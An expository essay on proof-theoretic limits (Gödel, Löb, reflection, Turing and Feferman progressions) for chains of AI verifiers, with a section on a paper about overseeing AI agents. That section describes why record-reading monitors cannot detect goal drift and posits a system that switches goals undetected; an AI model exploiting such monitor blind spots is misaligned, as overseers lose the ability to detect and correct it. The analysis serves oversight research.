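# Proof-theoretic limits on chains of AI systems verifying one another

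## How one reasoning system certifies another

When one AI system checks the work of another, the checker itself may be unreliable. A third system can check the checker, but proof theory, the branch of mathematical logic that studies proofs as mathematical objects, limits what a chain of such checkers can establish. The limits come from a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931 and another that Martin Löb published in 1955. Both concern formal systems of arithmetic, and they apply to any verifier whose reasoning such a system can model.

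As an example, three verifiers, T0, T1 and T2, are used to check the control software of a railway crossing. The lowest, T2, has proved that the software never leaves the barriers up while a train passes. T2 is too complicated for the railway's engineers to assess, but T1 has certified T2's reasoning, and T0 has certified T1's. The engineers have good reason to trust T0. How much reason does that give them to believe T2's conclusion about the barriers? And could T2 certify T0, so that nobody would have to take any of the three on trust?

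### Verifiers as theories

Modelling each verifier as a theory makes these questions precise. A theory here is a computably listed set of axioms that contains basic arithmetic, together with everything provable from them. The verifier accepts exactly the statements in its theory. Existing AI systems also accept many statements they cannot prove, so results about theories apply to them only to the extent that they behave like this idealised verifier.

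The standard example of a theory is Peano arithmetic (PA). It has a few axioms for counting, addition and multiplication, plus induction, the principle that if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. Elementary arithmetic (EA) is much weaker. It includes exponentiation but allows induction only for properties that a computer can check by a bounded search. ZFC, the usual axiomatisation of set theory, is far stronger than either.

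Arithmetic can describe a program that controls railway barriers, because a computer stores each state of the program as a number, so a sentence about numbers can express what the program does at step n. Arithmetic can also describe proofs, because a proof is a finite string of symbols, and a mechanical procedure turns any string into a code number and back. Pakhomov and Walsh (2018), in *Reflection Ranks and Ordinal Analysis*, set out the standard notation. The formula Prf_T(x, y) holds when x is the code of a proof in T of the sentence with code y. The provability predicate Pr_T(A) means that some number is the code of a proof of A in T. Con(T), the sentence that T is consistent, means that no number is the code of a proof of a contradiction in T.

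Most of what follows depends on an asymmetry between provability and unprovability. If T proves A, a search through all strings will eventually find a proof, and checking it is a finite calculation that even EA can carry out. So EA proves Pr_T(A) whenever Pr_T(A) is true. If T does not prove A, the search runs forever, and there may be no finite calculation that shows A is unprovable in T.

### What a certificate covers

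A theory is sound if all its theorems are true. Ideally, T0 would certify T1 by proving the single sentence "everything T1 proves is true". But Alfred Tarski showed that no formula of arithmetic picks out exactly the true sentences of arithmetic, so arithmetic has no such sentence. Logicians instead use reflection principles, which express soundness with a list of sentences rather than a single one. Local reflection for T consists of the sentence "if T proves A, then A" for each sentence A. Uniform reflection, RFN(T), consists of the sentence "for every number n, if T proves φ(n), then φ(n)" for each formula φ.

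The difference between local and uniform reflection matters when a verifier handles an unlimited number of cases. Suppose T0 can show that T1 proves, for each request a server receives, that the server will answer it. Local reflection lets T0 prove separate theorems for request 1, request 2, and so on, while uniform reflection lets it prove the general claim that the server answers every request.

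T0 can also certify T1 for a limited class of sentences. A single sentence is enough to express this, because arithmetic can define truth for each of the classes that matter. Each class is defined by a pattern of "for all" and "there is", followed by a condition a computer can check.

| Class | Form | Everyday claim | What must hold of a verifier for its claims of this class to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
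| Π1 | for all | The software never does X | It is consistent |
| Π2 | for all there is | The software answers every request | It is 1-consistent |
| Π3 | for all there is such that for all | Whatever bound one sets, the error eventually stays below it | It is 2-consistent |

Statements in the Σ classes begin with "there is" instead. "The software will eventually shut down" is Σ1, and "the error eventually stays below one per cent" is Σ2.

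Computer scientists who verify software use a classification that closely resembles this one. *Efficient Normalization of Linear Temporal Logic* (Esparza, Rubio and Sickert, 2023) describes a hierarchy of properties of running systems, with notation modelled on the Π and Σ classes of arithmetic. Any violation of a safety property, at level Π1, shows up within some finite stretch of the run. A recurrence property, at level Π2, requires that something happen infinitely often. Combinations of second-level properties cover everything expressible in linear temporal logic, a standard language for such specifications. The claim about errors in the table needs a third level because it ranges over every possible bound as well as every moment in time. *The Arithmetical Hierarchy* (2024) notes that most people first meet Π3 formulas in elementary analysis, where the definition of convergence has this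 form.

The last column of the table uses a graded notion of consistency. A theory is n-consistent if it is consistent with every true Πn sentence. Łełyk and Walsh (2025) note in *Descending Sequences in Reflection Hierarchies* that this is equivalent to soundness for Π(n+1) sentences, and that EA proves the equivalence.

Consistency, the property in the first row, is enough to ensure that a verifier is never wrong when it proves a claim of the form "this never happens". Suppose T proves that the barriers are never up while a train passes, but this is false. Then at some step the barriers are up with a train on the crossing. Simulating the software up to that step is a finite calculation, so T also proves that the barriers are up at that step, and T is inconsistent. If T0 proves Con(T2), and can confirm that T2 has proved the barriers safe, T0 can conclude that the barriers are safe.

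### The theorems of Gödel and Löb

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is that no consistent theory T proves Con(T). The proof begins with a general device, the diagonal lemma. For any property that arithmetic can express, there is a sentence D such that T proves "D is true if and only if the code of D has that property". Apply this to the property of being unprovable in T. The result is a sentence G for which T proves

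G ↔ ¬Pr_T(G).

Suppose T proves G. The proof is finite and can be checked mechanically, so T also proves Pr_T(G). But T proves that G is equivalent to ¬Pr_T(G), so it proves ¬Pr_T(G) as well and is inconsistent. So if T is consistent, it does not prove G.

The argument just made is elementary enough to formalize in T, so T proves "if Con(T), then ¬Pr_T(G)". Since ¬Pr_T(G) is equivalent to G, T also proves "if Con(T), then G". If T proved Con(T), it would therefore prove G, which a consistent T does not. Hence a consistent T does not prove Con(T), which is the second theorem.

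Formalising the argument inside T requires Pr_T to meet three conditions, which are due to Löb. First, if T proves A, then T proves Pr_T(A). Second, T proves that if A and "A implies B" are both provable, then so is B. Third, T proves that if A is provable, then Pr_T(A) is also provable. The usual definition of provability meets all three. *Provability of Consistency* (2026) stresses that the theorem concerns one specific formula, so it does not by itself exclude every form of self-verification.

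A theory's proof of its own consistency would have been poor evidence anyway, because an inconsistent theory proves every sentence, including the one asserting its consistency. A proof of Con(T) in T therefore could not distinguish a consistent verifier from an inconsistent one.

The theorem also shows why consistency is not enough for the second row of the table. Since PA does not prove Con(PA), adding ¬Con(PA) to PA produces no contradiction. The resulting theory is consistent, but it proves the false statement that PA contains a proof of a contradiction. If a server searches through all the proofs of PA and answers its one request only when it finds a contradiction, the theory proves that the server will eventually answer, although it never will. A verifier built on this theory would always be right when it proved that software never does something, but could be wrong when it proved that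 software eventually does something.

Löb's theorem concerns a more limited kind of self-certification than a proof of consistency. Löb showed that T can prove "if T proves A, then A", written Pr_T(A) → A, only if T already proves A. T therefore cannot prove even this much about a sentence it has not yet settled. Löb was led to the theorem by Leon Henkin's 1952 question about sentences that are equivalent to their own provability. The theorem implies that all such sentences are provable.

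Löb's theorem has a short proof from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose T proves Pr_T(A) → A, and let T + ¬A be T with the negation of A as an extra axiom. Since T + ¬A proves ¬A, it also proves ¬Pr_T(A), which says that T does not prove A. It can also prove that if T does not prove A, then T + ¬A is consistent, because a contradiction in T + ¬A would give a proof of A in T. So T + ¬A proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem it must then be inconsistent, and so T proves A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* gives a direct proof from Löb's three conditions and notes that Gödel's theorem is the special case in which A is a contradiction.

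Suppose a verifier T0 examines an exact copy of itself that will report on the barriers, and T0 tries to prove in advance that a favourable report can be relied on. By Löb's theorem, T0 can prove "if the copy proves the barriers safe, they are safe" only if T0 can already prove the barriers safe, in which case it does not need the copy's report. This is a practical difficulty for AI systems that must approve their successors, and LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* calls it the Löbian obstacle.

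### Certificates compose

In the chain of three, suppose T0 proves Con(T1) and T1 proves Con(T2). Although T0 has never examined T2, it can prove Con(T2) by the following argument.

1. Suppose that T2 proves a contradiction.
2. That proof is a finite object, so T1 can check it, and T1 proves that T2 is inconsistent.
3. T1 also proves Con(T2), as T0 can confirm by checking T1's proof.
4. So T1 is inconsistent. But T0 proves that T1 is consistent, so the supposition in step 1 is false.

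In the second step, T0 has to establish that T1 would succeed in checking a proof that T0 does not have. Pakhomov and Walsh note that EA proves its own Σ1-completeness, meaning that EA proves the statement that every true Σ1 sentence is a theorem of EA. EA has finitely many axioms, so T0 can confirm one by one that T1 has them all, which completes the step.

The argument is even shorter for stronger certificates. The statement that T2 is n-consistent is a Π(n+1) sentence. If T0 has certified that T1 is n-consistent, it has also certified that T1 is sound for Π(n+1) sentences. So when T1 proves that T2 is n-consistent, T0 can accept that conclusion. The guarantee does not weaken, however many links of this kind the chain contains.

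When a chain mixes different kinds of certification, one weak link near the top weakens the guarantees from every link below it. Let T2 be PA, let T1 be PA plus the axiom that PA is 1-consistent, and let T0 be PA plus the axiom Con(T1). T1 certifies PA for claims like "the software answers every request". T0 certifies T1 only as consistent, which covers claims like "the software never does X", and so T0 obtains only Con(PA). If T0 could prove that PA is 1-consistent, it would prove that PA is consistent with every true Π1 sentence. Con(T1) is a Π1 sentence and an axiom of T0, so T0 would prove the consistency of PA plus Con(T1), which is T0 itself. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules this out.

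In the railway example, certificates compose, so if each one in the chain establishes at least consistency, T0 can prove that the barriers are never up while a train passes. The engineers' confidence in the barriers then depends only on their confidence in T0 and on how accurately the formal claim describes the actual crossing.

### Certificates cannot run in a circle

The engineers also asked whether T2 could certify T0 and close the loop. It cannot if T0 is consistent. If T0 proves Con(T1), T1 proves Con(T2) and T2 proves Con(T0), then composing the three certificates gives a proof of Con(T0) in T0, so T0 is inconsistent. Łełyk and Walsh give the argument for a loop of any length, so two consistent systems cannot certify each other either.

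If two theories prove each other consistent, both are inconsistent. The first is inconsistent by the argument just given. Its inconsistency is a checkable fact, so the second theory proves it, contradicting its own proof that the first is consistent. Certifying the stronger property of n-consistency does not help, because n-consistency implies consistency for every n.

Certifying an upgrade fails for a related reason. Suppose T1 has all the axioms of T0 and some more. Any contradiction in T0 is then also a contradiction in T1, so if T0 proved Con(T1), it would also prove Con(T0), which it cannot do if it is consistent. A consistent verifier therefore cannot certify a successor that accepts everything it accepts, whether or not the successor accepts more.

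A consistent verifier can thus certify only theories of strictly lower consistency strength than its own. A theory S is below T in consistency strength if a fixed base theory proves that Con(T) implies Con(S). *Nonlinearity and illfoundedness in the hierarchy of large cardinal consistency strength* (2022) explains that if a consistent T extends the base theory and proves Con(S), then S is strictly below T. But T need not contain S. According to *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018), one could prove Con(PA) in a theory that neither contains PA nor is contained in it. This theory would combine a weak core of arithmetic with an axiom that PA cannot prove, and that people could examine and accept on its own merits. A verifier that certifies PA may therefore be unable to prove many theorems of PA.

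### What the theorems leave open

Gödel's theorem and Löb's theorem restrict general certificates, but much useful checking does not need them.

Nothing prevents a verifier from proving a particular claim. If T0 can analyse the railway software itself, it can prove the barriers safe without assuming or proving that T1 or T2 is sound. Löb's theorem then also permits T0 to prove "if T0 proves the barriers safe, they are safe", but this is redundant because T0 has already proved them safe.

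A system can also check a proof it has been given. In *On a Hierarchy of Reflection Principles in Peano Arithmetic*, Nogina (2014) ranks reflection principles by strength. The weakest is "u is a proof of P, therefore P", where u is a given string of symbols. PA proves every instance, because either u is a proof of P, in which case PA proves P, or it is not, in which case PA can confirm that it is not. The next principle is "PA proves that u is a proof of P, therefore P", which PA cannot prove in general. Suppose P is a contradiction and u is not a proof of it. PA proves that u is not a proof of P, so it could also prove that u is one only if it were inconsistent. For this u and P, the principle therefore amounts to Con(PA). PA can check a given proof, but relying on a theorem that the check would succeed requires confidence in PA as a whole. If T2 gives T0 its actual proof about the barriers,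 and T0 accepts the axioms in it, T0 can check the proof line by line without relying on the chain.

A verifier can also certify a weaker one in full generality. ZFC proves Con(PA), the statement that Peano arithmetic (PA) is consistent. It also proves that PA plus Con(PA) is consistent, that the theory formed by adding this second consistency statement is consistent, and so on. A verifier that reasons in ZFC could therefore certify many verifiers that reason in PA.

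People may have grounds for trusting T0 that are not proofs in T0. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* emphasises that the second theorem concerns derivability within a particular system, and that mathematicians can argue conclusively for the consistency of many theories. A sceptic can demand a proof of whatever such an argument assumes, then a proof of whatever the new proof assumes, and so on without end. *The Consistency of Arithmetic* remarks that this regress was obvious even without Gödel. Gödel's theorem adds that we cannot end the regress by having a theory prove its own consistency.

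### Rising progressions and descending chains

Sequences of theories come in two kinds, and the limits just described affect them differently. In a rising progression, each theory adds trust in those before it. Walsh (2021), in *On the hierarchy of natural theories*, traces the idea to Alan Turing. The progression starts with a theory T, adds Con(T) as a new axiom, then adds the consistency of the enlarged theory, and so on. *Iterating reflection over intuitionistic arithmetic* (2024) considers versions in which each stage adds local or uniform reflection, which are stronger than consistency. In a descending chain, each theory proves that the next is consistent, or sound in some stated sense. The three railway verifiers form a descending chain.

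Reversing the first few stages of a rising progression gives a descending chain. Let T2 be PA, let T1 be PA + Con(PA), and let T0 be T1 + Con(T1). Then T0 certifies T1, and T1 certifies T2. Each certificate moves down one stage, so a chain of a hundred such links has to start a hundred stages above PA. Once the chain reaches PA, it can continue only to weaker verifiers, because PA can certify only those. More contrived theories can form endless chains, depending on the kind of soundness that each theory proves of the next.

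A system that builds and certifies its own successors produces a descending chain, in which each successor has less proof-theoretic strength than the system that approved it. If a laboratory instead replaces its verifiers with stronger ones, the old verifier cannot approve the new one, because no theory in a rising progression proves the axiom that the next stage adds. Somebody has to add that axiom from outside, on the grounds that anyone who accepts the axioms of a theory should also accept that they do not contradict one another.

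## Adding trust one level at a time, 1939–1962

In *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939), Alan Turing asked how much one could prove by endlessly adding consistency axioms to a theory. He wanted to avoid the effects of Gödel's theorem as far as possible. Each theory in the resulting progression leaves some truths unproved, but a later theory may prove them, so perhaps every truth is proved at some stage.

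### Counting past the finite stages

Peano arithmetic is PA_0, and the next stages of its progression are PA_1, PA_2 and so on. Anyone who accepts all of these theories can combine their axioms into a single theory, PA_ω. Since PA_ω does not prove its own consistency either, the progression continues with PA_(ω+1), which is PA_ω + Con(PA_ω).

The labels are ordinals, numbers that mark positions in a queue that may be infinitely long. The first position after all the finite ones is ω, followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on. The first position after all of those is ω·2. The sequence continues through ω·3, ω·4 and so on, and the first position after all of these is ω². The first position after ω², ω³ and every other finite power of ω is ω^ω.

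Ordinals measure the length of well-orderings, which are orderings where every descending sequence ends after finitely many steps. Any step down from ω, for example, lands on a finite number, and only finitely many steps can follow. A tower of theories needs this property because the case for trusting each stage rests on the stages below it, and that case would have no foundation if the descent never ended.

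Three rules define the whole progression:

- PA_0 = PA.
- PA_(α+1) = PA_α + Con(PA_α).
- If λ is a limit, meaning an ordinal such as ω with no immediate predecessor, PA_λ combines the axioms of every PA_α with α below λ.

Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger point out in *Feferman's completeness theorem* (2024) that Turing's own stages added local reflection. Local reflection implies consistency, and the argument below works for both.

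The third rule requires choosing a program. A theory needs a computable list of axioms, so PA_ω needs a program that lists them, and Con(PA_ω) is a sentence about whatever that program lists. A notation is a number that encodes an ordinal together with the programs needed to reach it. In Stephen Kleene's system O, if a is a notation for some ordinal, then 2^a is a notation for the next one. The number 3·5^e is a notation for a limit ordinal if program number e forever lists valid notations for larger and larger ordinals. Each finite ordinal has exactly one notation in O, but ω has infinitely many, because many different programs list ever larger finite ordinals.

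Turing observed that the choice does not affect the theorems of PA_ω. It does affect the theorems one stage later, because two programs may list the same axioms even though PA cannot prove that they do. The statement that one list is consistent may then imply things that the corresponding statement about the other list does not.

### Turing's trick at stage ω + 1

Turing proved that for every true Π1 sentence, there is a notation for ω + 1 such that PA_(ω+1) proves the sentence. Every true claim of the form "the software never does X" therefore has a proof just one stage above ω.

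Suppose the railway's engineers cannot prove that the barriers are never up while a train passes. Let M be a program that simulates the crossing software and halts if it ever finds the barriers up with a train on the crossing. The engineers want to prove that M runs forever. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson's 2011 blog post *What Alan T. did for his PhD* gives a simple version of Turing's construction. It uses a program P that lists the axioms of a theory U. P lists the axioms of PA and one further axiom for each number t, as follows.

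1. P runs M for t steps.
2. If M has not halted, P lists Con(PA_t).
3. If M has halted, P lists Con(U).

In the third case, P refers to the theory that P itself is listing. The recursion theorem allows a program to use its own code in this way.

Suppose M halts. Then Con(U) is an axiom of U, so U proves its own consistency and, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, is inconsistent. PA can carry out this reasoning, so it proves "if M halts, then U is inconsistent". The next stage, U + Con(U), therefore proves that M never halts, which means the barriers are safe.

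If M runs forever, P lists the axioms of PA and the sentences Con(PA_0), Con(PA_1), Con(PA_2) and so on, so U is PA_ω and U + Con(U) is a version of PA_(ω+1). If M halts, P does not describe a stage of the progression, and U is inconsistent. The proof in the previous paragraph is the same in both cases, so the engineers could build this tower for a crossing with a fatal fault, and its top level would still prove the barriers safe. Before relying on the top level, they would have to know that P gives a valid notation for ω. That amounts to knowing that M never halts, which is what they wanted to find out.

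In Turing's original version, a false sentence produces a notation that is its own successor, so one stage of the tower would have to lie below itself. A reader of Aaronson's post suggested a cruder trick, in which P lists a contradiction if M halts. Aaronson agreed that it would work, and supposed that Turing had wanted a program that provably lists only consistency statements for theories in the sequence. Both tricks hide the same information in the notation, though the cruder one is easier to spot.

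Turing wrote that the completeness theorem "as usual is of no value". It showed that his progression could prove Fermat's last theorem, then an open problem, if Fermat's last theorem was true. But anyone who accepted the notation needed for the proof would already be assuming that it was true.

No single notation works for every sentence. If a consistent theory proved every true Π1 sentence, we could decide whether any given program ever halts by running it while searching for a proof that it never halts. One of the two would succeed. But Turing had already shown that no program can solve this problem, called the halting problem.

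### Feferman's completeness theorem

Turing expected his progression to also reach true claims of the form "for all x there is a y", but he had no proof. Pakhomov and colleagues report that Solomon Feferman settled the question for all of arithmetic in 1962. If each stage adds uniform reflection, every true sentence of arithmetic has a notation along which the progression proves it. Adding only local reflection leaves some true sentences unprovable under every notation.

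Uniform reflection succeeds because it can imitate the ω-rule, which takes the infinitely many premises φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on, and concludes that φ(n) holds for every n. With this rule, every true sentence of arithmetic has a proof in the form of an infinite tree that a program can generate. *Reducing ω-model reflection to iterated syntactic reflection* (2021) explains that Feferman simulated the rule by iterating uniform reflection along a carefully selected notation. If a theory can prove that an earlier stage proves every instance φ(n), uniform reflection for that stage yields the general claim, but local reflection does not.

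Feferman's own proof is notoriously intricate. Pakhomov and colleagues give a much shorter one, in three steps.

1. They turn the sentence φ into an ordering. A program searches systematically for a way in which φ could fail. Its partial attempts form a tree, which has an infinite branch exactly when φ is false. Arranging the attempts in a suitable line gives a computable ordering L, which is a well-ordering exactly when φ is true.
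2. They show that PA proves φ once it has induction along L. This is the principle that if a property holds of an element of L whenever it holds of everything below, then it holds of every element.
3. They show that iterating uniform reflection along L, with one extra stage at the top, proves induction along L.

The third step uses Löb's theorem, which says that to prove a statement in PA, it is enough to prove in PA that if the statement is provable, it is true. The statement here is that each stage proves induction up to every point below it. If PA proves this, then for any stage b, PA proves that stage b proves induction up to each point below b. A later stage has uniform reflection for stage b, so it can conclude that induction holds up to all of those points, and therefore up to b itself. The statement thus follows from its own provability, so by Löb's theorem PA proves it.

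None of the three steps requires φ to be true. If φ is false, L contains an endless descent, but a progression along L still proves φ. Feferman's theorem therefore has the same defect as Turing's. It guarantees that every truth has a progression that proves it, but the same construction also produces one for every falsehood, and telling the two kinds apart requires knowing whether φ is true.

Feferman's construction bounds the length of the tower by ω^(ω^(ω+1)). Pakhomov and colleagues show that every true sentence of arithmetic has a proof along some notation for an ordinal below ω^ω, and that no smaller bound works for all sentences. For a true Π(2n+1) sentence, a notation for ω^(n+1) + 1 is enough. Π1 claims, such as "the software never does X", therefore need only ω + 1, as Turing found. Π3 claims, such as "whatever bound one sets, the error eventually stays below it", need only ω² +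 1.

Kleene's notations carry extra information, such as which elements are limits. If any computable ordering that PA proves to be linear can index the stages, then length ω^n + 1 is enough to prove any true Π(2n+1) sentence. Pakhomov and colleagues show that this bound is sharp, because for each n ≥ 1 some true Π(2n) sentence has no proof along any such ordering of length ω^n or less.

### Height does not measure difficulty

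Turing had hoped to measure a theorem's depth by how high a stage was needed to prove it. This works only if the theorems at each stage depend on the ordinal and not on the notation used for it. He proved that if every computable well-ordering can serve as a notation, a progression with this property proves no new theorems after the finite stages.

Suppose that some sentence B is provable at stage ω + 1 under every notation, but not at any finite stage. Take any program M, and form an ordering with one element for each step of M's run and one more element on top. If M runs forever, the ordering has length ω + 1, so the corresponding theory proves B. If M halts, the ordering is finite, so the theory does not prove B. Searching for a proof of B would then confirm that M runs forever whenever it does. This would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so no such B exists.

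Pakhomov and colleagues regard Feferman's theorem as a negative result for a similar reason. Every truth of arithmetic can be proved by some tower lower than ω^ω, so the height of the lowest tower that proves a sentence is a poor measure of the sentence's strength. They add that height does correspond to strength when the notations are natural, and logicians have used this to measure what each added level proves.

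However, nobody has defined "natural". Walsh (2022), in *A Robust Proof-Theoretic Well-Ordering*, judges this problem as vexing as defining a natural theory. He considers progressions in a richer language that can also refer to sets of numbers, and notes that two notations for the same ordinal can lead to theories that a standard base theory cannot prove equivalent. The differences vanish if the base theory is given an oracle that correctly answers whether one ordering fits inside another, though no program can supply all of those answers.

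### Choosing the next level

Suppose a laboratory builds a series of AI overseers, each of which trusts the ones below it. Adding one level is mechanical, since a short program can turn any list of axioms into the same list plus a statement that it is consistent. At a limit stage, which comes after infinitely many levels, the laboratory must also choose a program that lists the earlier levels, and it must be right that the program does this. No algorithm can check this in general. Turing's construction turns any program M into a candidate notation that is valid exactly when M runs forever, so a test for valid notations would solve the halting problem.

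The laboratory could avoid the choice by fixing one system of notations in advance, such as the standard one for ordinals below ω^ω. Turing considered this option and noted that a single theory then contains everything the tower can prove. Gödel's theorem applies to that theory, so the whole tower, like a single verifier, leaves some truths unproved. If the laboratory leaves the notations open instead, every truth of arithmetic can be proved, but somebody has the difficult task of deciding which notations to accept.

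The laboratory could make the choice once and for all by selecting a path through O, a sequence of notations that extend one another and cover every ordinal that has a notation. Feferman showed that uniform reflection along some such paths proves every truth of arithmetic. But in a comment that Aaronson added to his post, the mathematician François Dorais points out that Feferman and Clifford Spector found other paths that miss some true Π1 sentences. Any path along which reflection proves them all must be more complicated than O itself, and no formula of arithmetic can define O. Walsh concludes, as Feferman stressed, that we learn little from these completeness results about how anyone could come to know these truths.

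A finite tower avoids these problems. If a laboratory stacks a hundred overseers, each using the theory of the one below plus an axiom that this theory is consistent, the laboratory never has to choose a notation and needs only grounds for trusting the lowest theory.

Turing proposed dividing the work in open-ended towers between ingenuity and intuition. Ingenuity is the skill of finding proofs within given rules. Intuition is the capacity for spontaneous judgments that do not result from conscious reasoning, and he wrote that these judgments are "often but by no means invariably correct". With a complete progression, intuition would only have to recognise valid notations, and machines could do the rest. He wanted a system to show clearly which steps rely on intuition, to strain it as little as possible, and to give correct results whenever the intuitive steps are correct.

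### From "no machine can" to "humans can"

*The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, October 2026), a paper on the oversight of AI agents, begins from the work of Turing and Feferman. No mechanical test always recognises valid notations. AI models and the monitors that check them run on digital computers, so they are mechanical in the relevant sense. A rule-following system therefore cannot make every judgment it needs from its own rules and records, and the missing input must come from outside. The paper uses "anchor" for the point where this input enters. It concludes that for AI systems that serve human purposes, human judgment is "an ineliminable structural requirement".

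Two further results support the claim about outside input. First, if two runs of a system leave identical records but the system drifted from its goal in only one of them, no monitor that reads only the record can classify both correctly. For example, a reader cannot tell from a paper's bibliography alone whether a cited article exists. Second, no algorithm can always tell whether a system will keep its goal forever. A system could simulate an arbitrary program and switch goals if the program halts, so such an algorithm would solve the halting problem. Combining several algorithms does not remove this limit.

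Neither result singles out humans. The first proof does not assume that the monitor is a computer, so it applies equally to a person who reads only the record. A search of the literature settles the question about the bibliography, and software can perform that search. The second result rules out an algorithm that always answers and is always right. To do better, a human would need an ability that no algorithm has. Li and colleagues acknowledge this in their supplement, writing that the "human realization requires a separate argument", but the paper does not include one.

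Turing's own example suggests that people lack this ability. If M searches for a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem, no mathematician in 1939 could tell whether the corresponding notation was valid. Mathematicians found out in the 1990s from a proof of Fermat's last theorem that did not rely on intuition about ordinals. If a computer could simulate human judgment, the theorem about computers would apply directly to humans. Even if no computer could, it would not follow that people can recognise every valid notation.

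The theorems also don't prevent a machine from doing what people do, which is to accept some notations on good but inconclusive grounds and occasionally make mistakes. Whether people or machines choose better is an empirical question. Li and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, which found that humans and AI together did better than humans alone, but on average worse than the better of the two alone. People who check AI output sometimes miss errors and sometimes change correct answers into wrong ones.

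The paper's practical advice does not depend on humans having special powers, since either a person or a program can do the checking, as long as the checker corrects errors often enough. Li and colleagues model a long task as a series of units, each correct with probability at least p if all the earlier ones were. This guarantees that n units in a row are all correct with probability at least p^n. With p = 0.95, that bound falls below one half after 13 units, so a designer who wants at least even odds between checks should place them no more than 13 units apart. Unlike the certificates of consistency in a chain of proofs, this guarantee weakens with every step.

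Their case for human involvement ultimately rests on authority. Someone must have the authority to set and revise a system's goals, and they argue that in a system that serves human purposes, this authority belongs to people or their institutions. Because this is a claim about who should decide, it would hold even if a machine could recognise every valid notation.

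## What each added level proves, 1968–2003

Between 1968 and 2003, logicians worked out how much each added level of a tower of theories proves, using standard notation systems fixed in advance. This depends mainly on whether the new level adds the assumption that the theory below is consistent or that more of its theorems are true.

### Induction as trust in a weaker theory

In 1968 Georg Kreisel and Azriel Lévy showed that PA is equivalent to a weak theory plus the assumption that whatever that theory proves is true. Freund (2017), in *A Note on Iterated Consistency and Infinite Proofs*, states their result for primitive recursive arithmetic (PRA), which is somewhat stronger than EA. The result also holds for EA, so EA + RFN(EA) has exactly the theorems of PA.

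To see how reflection produces induction, let φ be a formula and let H be the statement that φ(0) holds and that φ(n + 1) holds whenever φ(n) does.

1. EA proves "H implies φ(3)" by applying the second half of H three times. A similar proof exists for every other number.
2. The recipe for these proofs is simple enough for EA to check. So EA proves "for every n, EA proves that H implies φ(n)".
3. Uniform reflection for EA turns this into "for every n, H implies φ(n)", which is induction for φ.

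Conversely, PA proves every instance of uniform reflection for EA. A procedure called cut elimination can rearrange any proof in EA so that its lines stay within a fixed level of complexity. PA can then prove by induction that every line is true.

In 1983, Daniel Leivant refined the match between induction and reflection. Let IΣn be EA plus induction for Σn formulas, so that PA is the union of IΣ1, IΣ2, IΣ3 and so on. Leivant showed that, for n ≥ 1, IΣn has the same theorems as EA plus reflection for Σ(n+1) sentences (Joosten 2012, *Π^0_1-ordinal analysis beyond first-order arithmetic*). The class goes up by one because "H implies φ(n)" is Σ2 when φ is Σ1 and H states the premises of induction for φ. IΣ1 is therefore EA plus the axiom that EA is 2-consistent. Letting a verifier use induction for more complicated properties amounts to letting it trust EA's proofs of more complicated claims.

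### The proof-theoretic ordinal

Logicians needed a scale of strength to compare towers, and Gerhard Gentzen's 1936 proof that PA is consistent supplied one. Gentzen used only elementary reasoning and induction along an ordering of length ε0, the first ordinal larger than all of ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on.

PA proves induction along each of these finite towers. If it proves induction up to α for every property, it can do the same up to ω^α by applying the first result to a more complicated property. But each proof in PA contains only finitely many such steps. PA does not prove induction up to ε0, because it would then prove its own consistency.

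Walsh explains why the strength of a theory can't be defined as the shortest ordinal along which induction proves the theory consistent: the result depends on how one describes the ordinal. Kreisel showed that induction along ω is enough for any reasonable theory if one describes ω in a sufficiently contrived way. The logician Lev Beklemishev showed that a contrived description can also make induction along a very long ordinal useless for proving consistency.

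The most common definition of a theory's proof-theoretic ordinal avoids the problem by not mentioning consistency. It defines the ordinal as the least upper bound of the order types of the computable well-orderings that the theory can prove to be well-ordered. To express "this ordering is a well-ordering", the theory needs a symbol X for an arbitrary set of numbers. To prove it, the theory must prove induction along the ordering for X. When PA has this symbol, and ordinary induction for formulas that contain it, its proof-theoretic ordinal is ε0.

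### A tower of consistency statements

Each new level of the progression PA, PA + Con(PA) and so on proves at least one new Π1 sentence, namely that the level below is consistent. But it does not prove any new computable function total. A theory proves a function total if it proves that some program for the function gives an output for every input.

Suppose PA + Con(PA) proves that a server answers every request. A modified server could also search for a contradiction in PA while it works on each request, and send a blank reply if it finds one first. PA alone proves that the modified server answers every request, because if PA is consistent, the original program eventually replies, and if PA is inconsistent, the search eventually succeeds. Since PA is consistent, the modified server always gives the same replies as the original. PA can therefore prove that the function the server computes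 is total by using the modified program, though it may not be able to prove that the original program always replies.

A similar argument shows that the proof-theoretic ordinal stays at ε0. Suppose PA + Con(PA) proves that an ordering L of the natural numbers is a well-ordering. Let L* be L restricted to the numbers n for which none of the first n strings is a proof of a contradiction in PA. If PA is inconsistent, L* is finite and therefore a well-ordering. If PA is consistent, L* is L. So PA alone proves that L* is a well-ordering, and since PA is in fact consistent, L* has the same length as L.

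Both arguments work for any true Π1 axiom, so a tower of consistency statements over PA, however high, does not raise the proof-theoretic ordinal or add a provably total function. Walsh notes that adding true axioms from a much larger class, which includes every true sentence of arithmetic, also leaves the ordinal unchanged.

### A tower of reflection principles

Trusting a theory's Σ1 theorems, which is equivalent to trusting its Π2 theorems, adds provably total functions. Logicians measure the gain with the fast-growing hierarchy, a sequence of functions F_α in which each function eventually outgrows any fixed number of repetitions of the earlier ones. Freund (2015), in *A Uniform Characterization of Σ1-Reflection over the Fragments of Peano Arithmetic*, considers uniform reflection for the Σ1 theorems of IΣn. For n ≥ 2, this principle is equivalent to the totality of the function whose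 index is a tower of n ω's. IΣn cannot prove that this function is total, because it would then prove that its own Σ1 theorems are true.

Full uniform reflection, including for formulas that mention X, also raises the proof-theoretic ordinal. PA can prove that, for every n, PA proves induction for X up to a tower of n ω's. Uniform reflection for PA turns this into a single statement that induction for X holds up to every such tower. Every ordinal below ε0 lies below one of these towers, so one round of reflection proves induction for X up to ε0 itself, the smallest ordinal for which PA alone cannot prove it.

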